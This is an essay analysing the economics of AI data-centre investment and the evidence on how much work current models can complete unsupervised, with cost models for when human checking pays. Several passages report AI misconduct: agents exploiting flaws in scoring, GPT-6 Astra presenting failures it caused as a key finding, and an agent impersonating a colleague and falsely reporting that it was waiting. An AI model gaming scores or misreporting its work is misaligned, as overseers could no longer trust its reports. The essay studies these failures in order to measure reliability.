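David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, wrote the best-known one, *AI's $600B Question*, in June 2024. He expected Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to reach $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. He doubled that figure to cover the cost of buildings, power and other equipment, then doubled it again so that whoever used the chips could earn a 50% margin. The result, $600 billion, was about $500 billion more than a generous guess at the industry's AI revenue.

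Cahn's $600 billion is the revenue needed to pay back one year's purchases over their whole life, with no return for investors. People often quote it as a yearly requirement, which is correct only if the industry keeps buying at the same rate. The figure also depends on the assumed margin, and would have been $400 billion at 75% instead of 50%. OpenAI was then selling only about $3.4 billion a year, and Anthropic has since reached twenty times that pace. But spending on data centres has also grown enormously, so the gap between required and actual revenue may not have closed.

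The consultancy Bain, in its *Technology Report* of September 2025, estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing it expected to use, and would fall $800 billion short. Bain got the $2 trillion by multiplying its forecast of data-centre investment, about $500 billion a year, by four, on the assumption that a healthy cloud business takes in four dollars of revenue for each dollar of yearly capital expenditure. With the five-year life, 10% return and 60% margin used above, $500 billion a year would eventually require $1.25 trillion of annual revenue. Bain's forecast of spending was much too low, since four companies will spend nearly 50% more than that forecast in 2026, four years before 2030.

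JPMorgan's estimate, from November 2025, was much lower than Bain's. The bank calculated that a 10% return on the roughly $5 trillion of AI investment it expected through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year in perpetuity, which it compared to an extra $35 a month from every iPhone user. The two estimates differ largely because of how they treat depreciation. JPMorgan's $650 billion is only 13% of $5 trillion, so a 10% return leaves very little for replacing chips. The formula above gives the same figure if the equipment lasts forever and 77% of revenue is left after running costs. With a five-year life and a 60% margin, it gives $2.5 trillion a year.

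These three calculations show how much revenue the equipment must generate, without assuming anything about autonomy or what customers would be buying. Two economic models instead estimate how much value AI could create.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave a low estimate of AI's effect on US productivity, a gain of roughly 0.66% over ten years. He took an existing estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within the decade, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early chatbots suggested labour savings of 27% on such tasks, or about 14% of their total cost once equipment and other expenses are included. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives the estimated productivity gain.

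Acemoglu's estimate amounts to about $215 billion a year by the end of the ten years on US output of $32.5 trillion, or $790 billion on world output of about $120 trillion. If sellers kept a fifth of the world figure, they would collect less than $160 billion a year. The 2026 data centres alone need more than twice that. So if Acemoglu is right, supervised use won't pay for the construction, and investors need something more.

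His result depends most on the 4.6%. The 23% used to calculate it came from a study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, which estimated what it would cost a company to build a system for each task. A general-purpose model spreads that cost over millions of customers. The experiments used chatbots from 2023 or earlier, which could help with a letter but couldn't carry out a task across several programs. Both inputs now look too low, but the method is sound and anyone can rerun it with newer inputs. If AI could save a quarter of the cost of 20% of all work, the gain would be 5%, or $6 trillion a year worldwide, and a fifth of that would be $1.2 trillion.

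GATE, a model that the research institute Epoch AI published in 2025, is at the opposite extreme. In it, investment buys computing, more computing lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model assumes that enough computing will eventually automate every task. Since wages make up about half of world output, automating all work would be so valuable that investors who foresaw it would immediately put in trillions of dollars, many times what anyone was spending when Epoch published the model. Epoch cautioned against treating the numbers as forecasts.

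GATE easily justifies 2026 spending, but only because it starts by assuming full automation. It also measures the benefit to the whole economy, and shareholders in companies that build data centres might receive only a small part of that. Anyone who accepts GATE's conclusion and then argues that large investments prove autonomy is coming would be reasoning in a circle.

### What Anthropic's share price implies

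A company's share price can depend on models becoming autonomous even if assistants would earn enough to pay for its data centres. Investors who buy at a high price need the company to cover the cost of its equipment and also increase its profits enough to justify what they paid.

In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) used Anthropic's October prospectus to estimate that the company would need $519 billion of yearly revenue by 2031 to justify its valuation, about $80 billion more than Google makes now. Jared Bernstein chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Joe Biden, and he and the economist Ryan Cummings had argued before that AI stocks looked like a bubble.

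The estimate assumes that a buyer wants a return of 10% a year until 2031, which gives the value Anthropic must reach by then. Dividing that value by 21.3, the ratio of share price to expected earnings for large US technology companies, gives the annual profit Anthropic must be making. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic keeps 30% of its revenue as profit before tax and 23.7% after tax, so dividing the after-tax profit by 23.7% gives the revenue it needs.

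The published figure of $519 billion doesn't quite match the stated assumptions. With a starting value of $2 trillion and 10% annual growth for five years, these steps give about $638 billion. Getting $519 billion requires a starting value of about $1.6 trillion, near the bottom of the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion range that Bernstein and Cummings give for the valuation. The conclusion holds either way, since both figures are several times what Anthropic earns today.

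Their result is most sensitive to the profit margin, which they set at 30%, a little more generous than the 23.9% typical of large technology companies. If Anthropic could keep 50% before tax, as a few of the most profitable technology companies do, the $519 billion figure would fall to about $311 billion. Price cuts and expensive computing currently make such a margin hard to imagine.

Nothing in the calculation mentions autonomy, so a further step is needed to connect it with the price. Let A be what the company would be worth today if its models always needed supervision, and F what it would be worth if they became fully autonomous. If investors think autonomy has a probability p, a fair price P is the average of the two values weighted by their chances, P = pF + (1 − p)A. Rearranging gives:

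p = (P − A) / (F − A)

For example, suppose P is $1.75 trillion, the middle of the range that Bernstein and Cummings give, and Anthropic would be worth $0.75 trillion with supervised models and $5.75 trillion with autonomous ones. The price is then $1 trillion above the supervised value, and autonomy would add $5 trillion, so p is 1/5, or 20%. An investor who thinks autonomy is more likely than that should find the shares cheap.

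The values of A and F in this example are made up, and the implied probability depends heavily on them. Raising A to $1.25 trillion cuts the probability to 11%. If autonomy would make Anthropic worth only $2.75 trillion, because competitors would have it too, the probability rises to 50%. The research firm New Constructs thinks the company may be worth $144 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*. Using that figure for A gives a probability of 29%.

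Bernstein and Cummings's assumptions about return, price ratio and margin help put a realistic number on A. Under these assumptions, a value of $0.75 trillion today corresponds to revenue of about $240 billion in 2031, which is three times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October and would require growth of 24% a year. A value of $1.75 trillion corresponds to about $560 billion, or growth of 47% a year. An investor who thinks Anthropic can reach $560 billion by selling supervised models doesn't need autonomy, because A then equals P and the implied probability is zero.

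Growth of 47% a year is hard to sustain for five years at this size, even for a company whose quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold in a year. $560 billion is also more than a third of that software spending, so Anthropic would probably need some of the money that now pays wages, which it could also win with supervised agents.

The implied probability has other weaknesses. It allows only two outcomes, but a model might do some jobs alone and need close supervision in others. Investors also dislike risk, so they may pay less than the weighted average, and the probability they believe in could be higher than the formula gives. If full autonomy made models so cheap that no developer earned much, F could be lower than A. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026), Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, argues that the inputs to such valuations usually matter far more than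 the mathematics, and doubts that anyone can say what the AI industry will look like in five years. The formula is still useful for finding out what two investors disagree about. One may expect autonomy sooner, while the other thinks assistants will sell better.

### How supervised use could be enough

The case for supervised AI rests on the size of the wage bill. Suppose that half of the roughly $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year pays for work at a computer, and that supervised models save 10% of the cost of that work. Employers would save $3 trillion a year. If they paid a fifth of that to AI sellers, it would come to $600 billion, more than the $365 billion that the 2026 data centres need. No job would have to disappear completely, and employers would have a good reason to buy because they would keep the other four-fifths of the savings.

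A saving of 10% is at the bottom of BCG's range of 10% to 20% for the least ambitious health insurers. If every sale went through a developer with Anthropic's present costs, customers would have to pay about $760 billion and the saving would have to be 13%, still within BCG's range. But BCG's estimate is weak evidence for the whole world, because it covers one industry and BCG sells advice on using AI. Saving an adjuster an hour also saves the insurer no money until it gives her more claims or employs fewer adjusters.

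The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about the sellers' share of the saving. If they collected a tenth instead of a fifth, they would get $300 billion and miss the target. Nobody knows what share they will get, and competition is already pushing prices down. Lower prices can also bring in more customers, which is how Anthropic's revenue could grow 47% in a quarter despite the $600 million it gave up in price cuts and discounts.

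Existing customers seem to want much more once they start. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much on average. They may be experimenting and could cut back, but a customer that increases its spending ninefold has probably found a use for the current models that justifies the price.

A longer boom is harder to defend on the same assumptions. To support $1 trillion a year of construction for five years, sellers would need to take in $2.5 trillion a year, and supervised models would have to save about 42% of the cost of all computer work. BCG's figures for insurers that rebuild whole processes around agents reach that level. But an insurer can save that much only if people check just a small part of the agents' work. Most of the work would then be unattended, even if employees still handled the unusual cases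 and nobody would call the system fully autonomous.

Defenders of the spending can also reasonably argue that the companies don't have to decide on all five years now, because they set their budgets a year or so at a time. If sales of supervised models disappoint in 2027, they can build less in 2028. The $2.5 trillion would then never be needed, and shareholders would have to worry only about the data centres already built. But the companies have less freedom to cut back as they sign contracts for later years, and Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

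## How much work can current models finish without a person?

Models would have to do a lot of work that nobody checks to support several more years of data-centre construction at $1 trillion a year. By late 2026 the best public models could finish many well-specified software tasks alone, including some that would take a skilled person more than a day. They were much less dependable at ordinary office work, where somebody has to judge whether the result is good enough.

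### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much a model can do alone. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

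METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the average human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

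The 27 hours therefore measure how hard a task is for people. An agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than a person.

METR needed new tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy for current models. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In early 2026, for example, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

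Because the tasks changed, the one-hour and 27-hour figures are only roughly comparable. Taken at face value, the rise is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter, which would fit with progress having sped up. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought that forecast much too conservative. The November figure is slightly above the January forecast, on harder tasks.

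A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed or fail consistently at particular tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that can find out which tasks its agents always get right could let them do those unsupervised and give the others to staff.

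But METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success. The people METR timed had also never seen the project before, and METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. An engineer who has worked on the same software for years might do a "27-hour" task much faster, so an agent with a 27-hour time horizon may save an employer far fewer than 27 hours of that engineer's time.

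### What happens when half the time isn't good enough

An insurer could not let an agent pay claims alone if half the payments were wrong. METR also publishes time horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling. If *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the time horizon at success rate *p* is:

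H(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals one, which leaves *h*. At 80% the bracket equals a quarter, so the answer depends on *β*. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found 80% time horizons about five times shorter than 50% ones, which implies a *β* of about 0.86. If that still holds for a model with a 27-hour time horizon, the formula gives these results:

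| Success rate required | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The bottom rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects time horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% time horizon. If the 99% time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would pass an hour in less than a year.

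### Agents at work inside AI companies

OpenAI has begun to publish how its agents do on work its employees give them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) was subtitled "The jagged frontier", a common phrase for models' uneven abilities. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Some researchers' agents used $23,000 of computing in a day, so agents aren't always cheaper than salaried staff.

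These results are well below what an investor might expect from METR's headline number. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated how much real work agents can do. Naam compares the companies' internal figures at 80% success with estimates for the same models based on METR's tests. The estimates are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

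Naam's article also compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with an extrapolation from METR's data, which gives the best model of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the agents reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

If the 12-minute figure is right, success depends less on task length in real work than in METR's tests. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens METR's time horizon about fivefold. The comparable drop at OpenAI is at least tenfold, from tasks of two to four hours, of which agents finish nearly half, to tasks of 12 minutes. Agents there seem to complete many long tasks but also fail a fair number of short ones, perhaps because the request was vague or they lacked some fact that every employee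 knows. An employer would then gain less than it hoped from splitting a job into short tasks.

Naam's comparison has weaknesses, some of which the article discusses. Employees may ask agents to do things that nobody could do. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 80%. The data also leave out Anthropic, which has published less and whose models may do better. But OpenAI, which has a strong commercial reason to make its agents look good, also reported that they do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

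Agents with these limits may still greatly speed up research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions another METR study from November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't check the claim. If the claim is correct, Anthropic is achieving much of what Mowshowitz calls its core business plan, which is to use models to build better models, while people still supervise the work.

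### Tests built on paid work

Three tests, which set very different standards, measure models on work that people do for a living. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test, which used tasks from its own office. The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, uses 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed. For OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks covering 44 occupations.

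| Test | Who judges | What the model gets | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's office tasks | Epoch, by the standard it sets for staff | An assignment, for which it must gather the context itself | The work meets every requirement, so Epoch could automate the task |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators who compare the work with the freelancer's | The client's brief and files, with no feedback on drafts | A reasonable client would accept the work |
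| GDPval | Experts in the occupation, who don't know which version is the model's | Full instructions and reference files, with no feedback on drafts | The work is at least as good as the expert's |

Epoch's test is the most recent and the most relevant to unattended work. In October 2026 the leaders among six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average across five kinds of task. None of the work passed, and Hong and her colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision if an employee had handed it in. In November Hong tested the two newest leading models and four others, and again none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

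Some of the mistakes would be hard to catch without redoing part of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion. Fable 5.1's mistake in a design task was easier to see. Epoch gave it many examples of the house style, and it produced a chart too crowded to read.

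Epoch's average also understates progress, because the institute drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. When an Epoch researcher ran an earlier version of the experiment in February, AI failed every task. Epoch's office is also small and unusual, since its staff spend much of their time planning research. A company with more routine paperwork might be able to hand over more work to AI.

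The Remote Labor Index gives the lowest scores. When the test came out, the best agent produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 did so on four. Evaluators found that 45.6% of the agents' deliverables were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still reported a failure rate above 95%. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out months later, and at METR's reported pace, its time horizons have roughly quadrupled since April. Sceptics who quote the April figure as current are probably understating what agents can do.

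GDPval scores are far higher. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Newer models have probably scored higher, but even the March score would seem to support the boldest claims about office work.

In the same spring, models succeeded on 83% of tasks in GDPval and less than 5% in the Remote Labor Index, mostly because the tasks are different. Many GDPval tasks require a single document, spreadsheet or set of slides, and the instructions contain what the model needs. The Remote Labor Index includes animations, architectural plans and video games, for which the model has to make several files that work together and look right. A model that writes a better memo than a lawyer may still be unable to produce a usable floor plan.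 GDPval also leaves out work that comes before the instructions exist. For example, before anyone can write a report on a damaged kitchen, a claims adjuster has to find out what happened, sometimes from a reluctant claimant.

GDPval's pass mark doesn't show whether an employer could use the work unchecked, because graders compare two versions and choose the one they prefer. A model that writes a better report than an expert nine times out of ten may still make a ruinous error the tenth time. Epoch's method does assess whether the work is fit to use.

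Results also depend on which occupations a test covers. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a rival test with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and argue that the most advanced models will matter most in a few valuable fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though they rate it poorly at software engineering. They also point out that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. If they are right, better models may bring in a lot of money from chip designers without taking over much of the work at an insurer.

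### Work that a computer can check

Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the result. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed proof checkers, which are programs that verify every step. A week earlier, OpenAI had released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem in optimisation, which also passed a proof checker. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

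Automatic checking helps in two ways. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and a computer can score millions of attempts at a proof or a program. Once the model is in use, failed attempts matter less because a computer can discard them. If a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 50 attempts, and the checker will find that proof. An insurer can ask an agent to value the same damaged kitchen 50 times, but has no program that can pick out the right value.

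Some alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, is also easy to score. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents working as researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Many people would have expected this kind of creative work to stay with humans for longer. But humans had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them.

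Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE*, also from August, by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asking which was better. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would average 50% and usually score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even the best model's result is barely distinguishable from luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

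The people's 77% is also a reason to treat the test with caution. If experts often disagree about which proposal is better, some pairs may have no right answer, and a model could have good judgement that differs from theirs. It's still striking that the models' scores didn't improve while time horizons on software tasks were doubling every few months.

METR found that models have improved somewhat on tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On coding and optimisation tasks, however, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched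 or beat the skilled people tested.

Most jobs mix work that is easy to check with work that requires judgement. An agent can check an insurance claim against the policy's dates and limits, and a simple program can confirm the result. Deciding whether the claimant is lying about the cause of a fire takes judgement, and the insurer may never learn the truth. Companies can make some of this work easier to check, but only where suitable records exist, such as the weather records Allianz used to confirm claims for spoiled food.

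### Which promises have come true?

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set the most specific of its recent targets, an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) said on September 6 that the company's measurements showed it had met the target. The post defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so agents that finish fewer than half of much shorter tasks without help could still meet it. OpenAI promised a system that works under human direction, and it has a good claim to have delivered one.

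When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The model had just scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. But a model that Epoch wouldn't trust with its charts and pilot experiments doesn't meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's own charter, which covers most paid work. The business professor Ethan Mollick's term for Fable 5.2, "jagged AGI", is more accurate because it describes a model that can solve research problems but still fails at some office tasks.

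Two other promises are close to being met. Agents can complete many day-long software tasks when somebody specifies them well, though they also fail at many. They are also getting better at routine computer work, such as filling in forms and updating customer records. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Agents this accurate are useful to a clerk who checks the results, and a few more improvements of this size might let an employer stop checking the simplest tasks.

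Judging by the evidence of late 2026, models are still far from full autonomy across a whole job. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but even that system would work "under human supervision". The company says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

How distant full autonomy is depends on whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 will grow to about 590 hours, or 15 working weeks, by March 2028. The same rate would raise OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success from 12 minutes to a little over four hours. Naam doubts that it will happen so fast, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period on which to base a forecast,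 but OpenAI's figures are the best public evidence so far of how quickly agents are improving at work that somebody needed done.

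## Why do capable models still need supervision?

A capable model still needs supervision when checking its work costs less than the mistakes that checking would prevent. To judge this, an employer needs to know which tasks the model fails at and how much damage those failures do, which even a high average success rate doesn't show.

An insurer can let an agent work unsupervised on the kinds of claim it always gets right. But if the agent fails on a random tenth of all claims, someone has to check every claim to find the errors.

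*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its idea of reliability from aviation and nuclear engineering. A reliable agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools, recognises when it is likely to be wrong, and does limited damage when it fails. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The newer models were much more accurate but only a little more reliable. They often failed at tasks they had completed in another run, and rewording an instruction could change the outcome. Overall, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but on one of the two benchmarks they were no better than older models at identifying their own wrong answers. An insurer would need a model to do this so that doubtful claims could be sent to staff.

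The two benchmarks together contain only 191 tasks, and the models of autumn 2026 were released too late to be included in the study. Its method is useful whatever the newest models score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms set a minimum result for each measure before testing and not merge the measures into one score. A merged score could hide a rare but ruinous failure behind good results elsewhere.

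### How small errors add up

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right with probability *s*, its errors are independent and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing *N* steps is:

P = s^N

A fifty-step task succeeds about 61% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 95% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step would look trivial on a benchmark, but it cuts failed tasks from two in five to one in twenty.

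The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, and a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord found that this roughly matched METR's early data on time horizons, and took this as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from their mistakes.

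Agents are much more likely to finish a long task if they can repair their own errors. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs 80% of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.2%, and completes fifty steps about 90% of the time, compared with 61% without repairs. But agents seem to recover less often in longer tasks, where they need it most. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports that agents recovered from 84.4% of failures within three further checks on the smallest workloads, but from only 69.6% on workloads about sixteen times larger. Allowing seven checks instead of three raised the recovery rate by less than four percentage points.

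An agent can also fail to notice that anything is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In 72% of the 95 failed runs in the study, the agents had received evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because most runs in which an agent caught its mistake in time succeeded and so weren't in the sample.

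The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which an agent's repeated runs at the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If errors were independent, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases.

Errors that cluster in this way can raise the number of completed tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on half its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes 68% of fifty-step tasks, instead of the 61% it would complete if errors were spread evenly. But retrying seldom helps with a task the agent can't do. An agent that misreads a policy clause may also misread it on every claim, so the insurer could make the same wrong payment thousands of times. A human adjuster with the same misunderstanding would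 affect only the claims they handle.

Employers can't safely use an agent's performance on short tasks to predict its performance on long ones. Zhao asked two open models to carry out calculations of different lengths. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. An agent that gets 99% of steps right in a short trial may therefore get a smaller share right on a long job.

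Ord now thinks an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. If so, an employer could supervise an agent a little less closely once it had worked for an hour without failing. But Zhao proves that METR's success curves cannot establish that the rate declines, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce the same curves.

### When does dropping the human check pay?

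An employer can compare the cost of supervised and unattended work directly. Let *c* be the model's cost per task, *v* the cost of checking the result, *h* the cost of having a person redo the task, *L* the loss from an unnoticed error, and *p* the model's success rate. The expected costs are:

- Supervised: c + v + (1 − p)h
- Unattended: c + (1 − p)L

The model's cost is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Dropping the check pays when:

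(1 − p)(L − h) < v

If a check costs $30, redoing a task $100 and an unnoticed error $500, the insurer should keep checking until the model's success rate exceeds 92.5%. At 90%, checking every task and redoing the failures costs an average of $40 per task, while leaving errors unnoticed costs $50.

Supervised use becomes worthwhile at a much lower success rate. It costs less than having a person do the whole task when c + v is less than p × h, so if the model costs almost nothing to run, a success rate of just over 30% is enough. Between 30% and 92.5%, the insurer saves money by using the model with supervision but would lose money by using it without. AI companies can therefore sell a lot of software long before their models are ready to work unattended.

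The success rate a model needs before the employer can drop the check depends mostly on how much an error costs. The table keeps the other two costs the same. Its last column shows how many results in a row must be correct before the employer can be 95% confident that the model has reached the required rate. These numbers come from a standard statistical rule that *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies to AI.

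| Loss from an unnoticed error | Success rate needed | Correct results in a row |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 92.5% | about 40 |
| $5,000 | 99.4% | about 490 |
| $50,000 | 99.94% | about 5,000 |

An employer can collect 40 results in an afternoon, but collecting 5,000 could take months, and a cautious employer would start again whenever the vendor replaced the model. In Lijo's example, a small Claude model wrote 140 short financial briefs without an error. At the costs he assumed, about 67 would have been enough to stop the review.

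*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much OpenAI's GPT-5 could save if an expert reviewed all its work and redid whatever fell short. The average task cost $361 when an expert did it and less than a dollar when GPT-5 did, which is 474 times cheaper. But reviewing GPT-5's version cost $86, and that version beat the expert's only 39% of the time. With reviewing and redoing included, using GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper than using the expert alone.

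Later models have done much better. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4, which would make the process about 2.4 times cheaper at the same costs. Even a perfect model could make it only about four times cheaper, because every review would still cost $86. The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Graders labeled about 3% of GPT-5's losses to the expert as catastrophic.

Both the GDPval estimate and the rule for dropping the check assume that a check catches every error. If it catches only a share *d*, dropping it pays when:

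d(1 − p)(L − h) < v

A careless check can cost more than no check. With the original costs and a model that is right 90% of the time, the average cost is $60 with a check that catches half the errors and $50 without one.

Lijo shows mathematically that a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the consequences of errors will check less as the model improves. Under his assumptions, until the model is good enough to need no checking, improving it makes the work faster but doesn't change the share of finished work that contains an error.

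### Twenty attempts at one statistical problem

An experiment from June 2026 shows how much one model's work can vary when it attempts the same task repeatedly. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 competition for statisticians. Each entrant had to write a single script to analyse 7,700 datasets without seeing the data first. The script had to estimate the effect of a treatment that wasn't assigned at random, so treated and untreated people might have differed in other ways too. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the correct answers.

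The researchers had the model write 20 scripts independently and ran each on all 7,700 datasets. They compared the results with those of nine entries from teams of PhD-level statisticians, some deliberately simple methods, and some methods the organisers added after the competition.

Three scripts failed to run, and five ran but made extreme errors. Perrett and colleagues measured a script's typical error in standard deviations of the outcome, a unit in which 0.8 counts as a large effect. The five worst scripts had typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion. The human experts' typical errors varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.029. Four more scripts did worse than the human experts, but not extremely so. The remaining eight were about as accurate as the mid-ranked human entries, although they understated how uncertain their estimates were. None of the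 scripts matched the best human entries.

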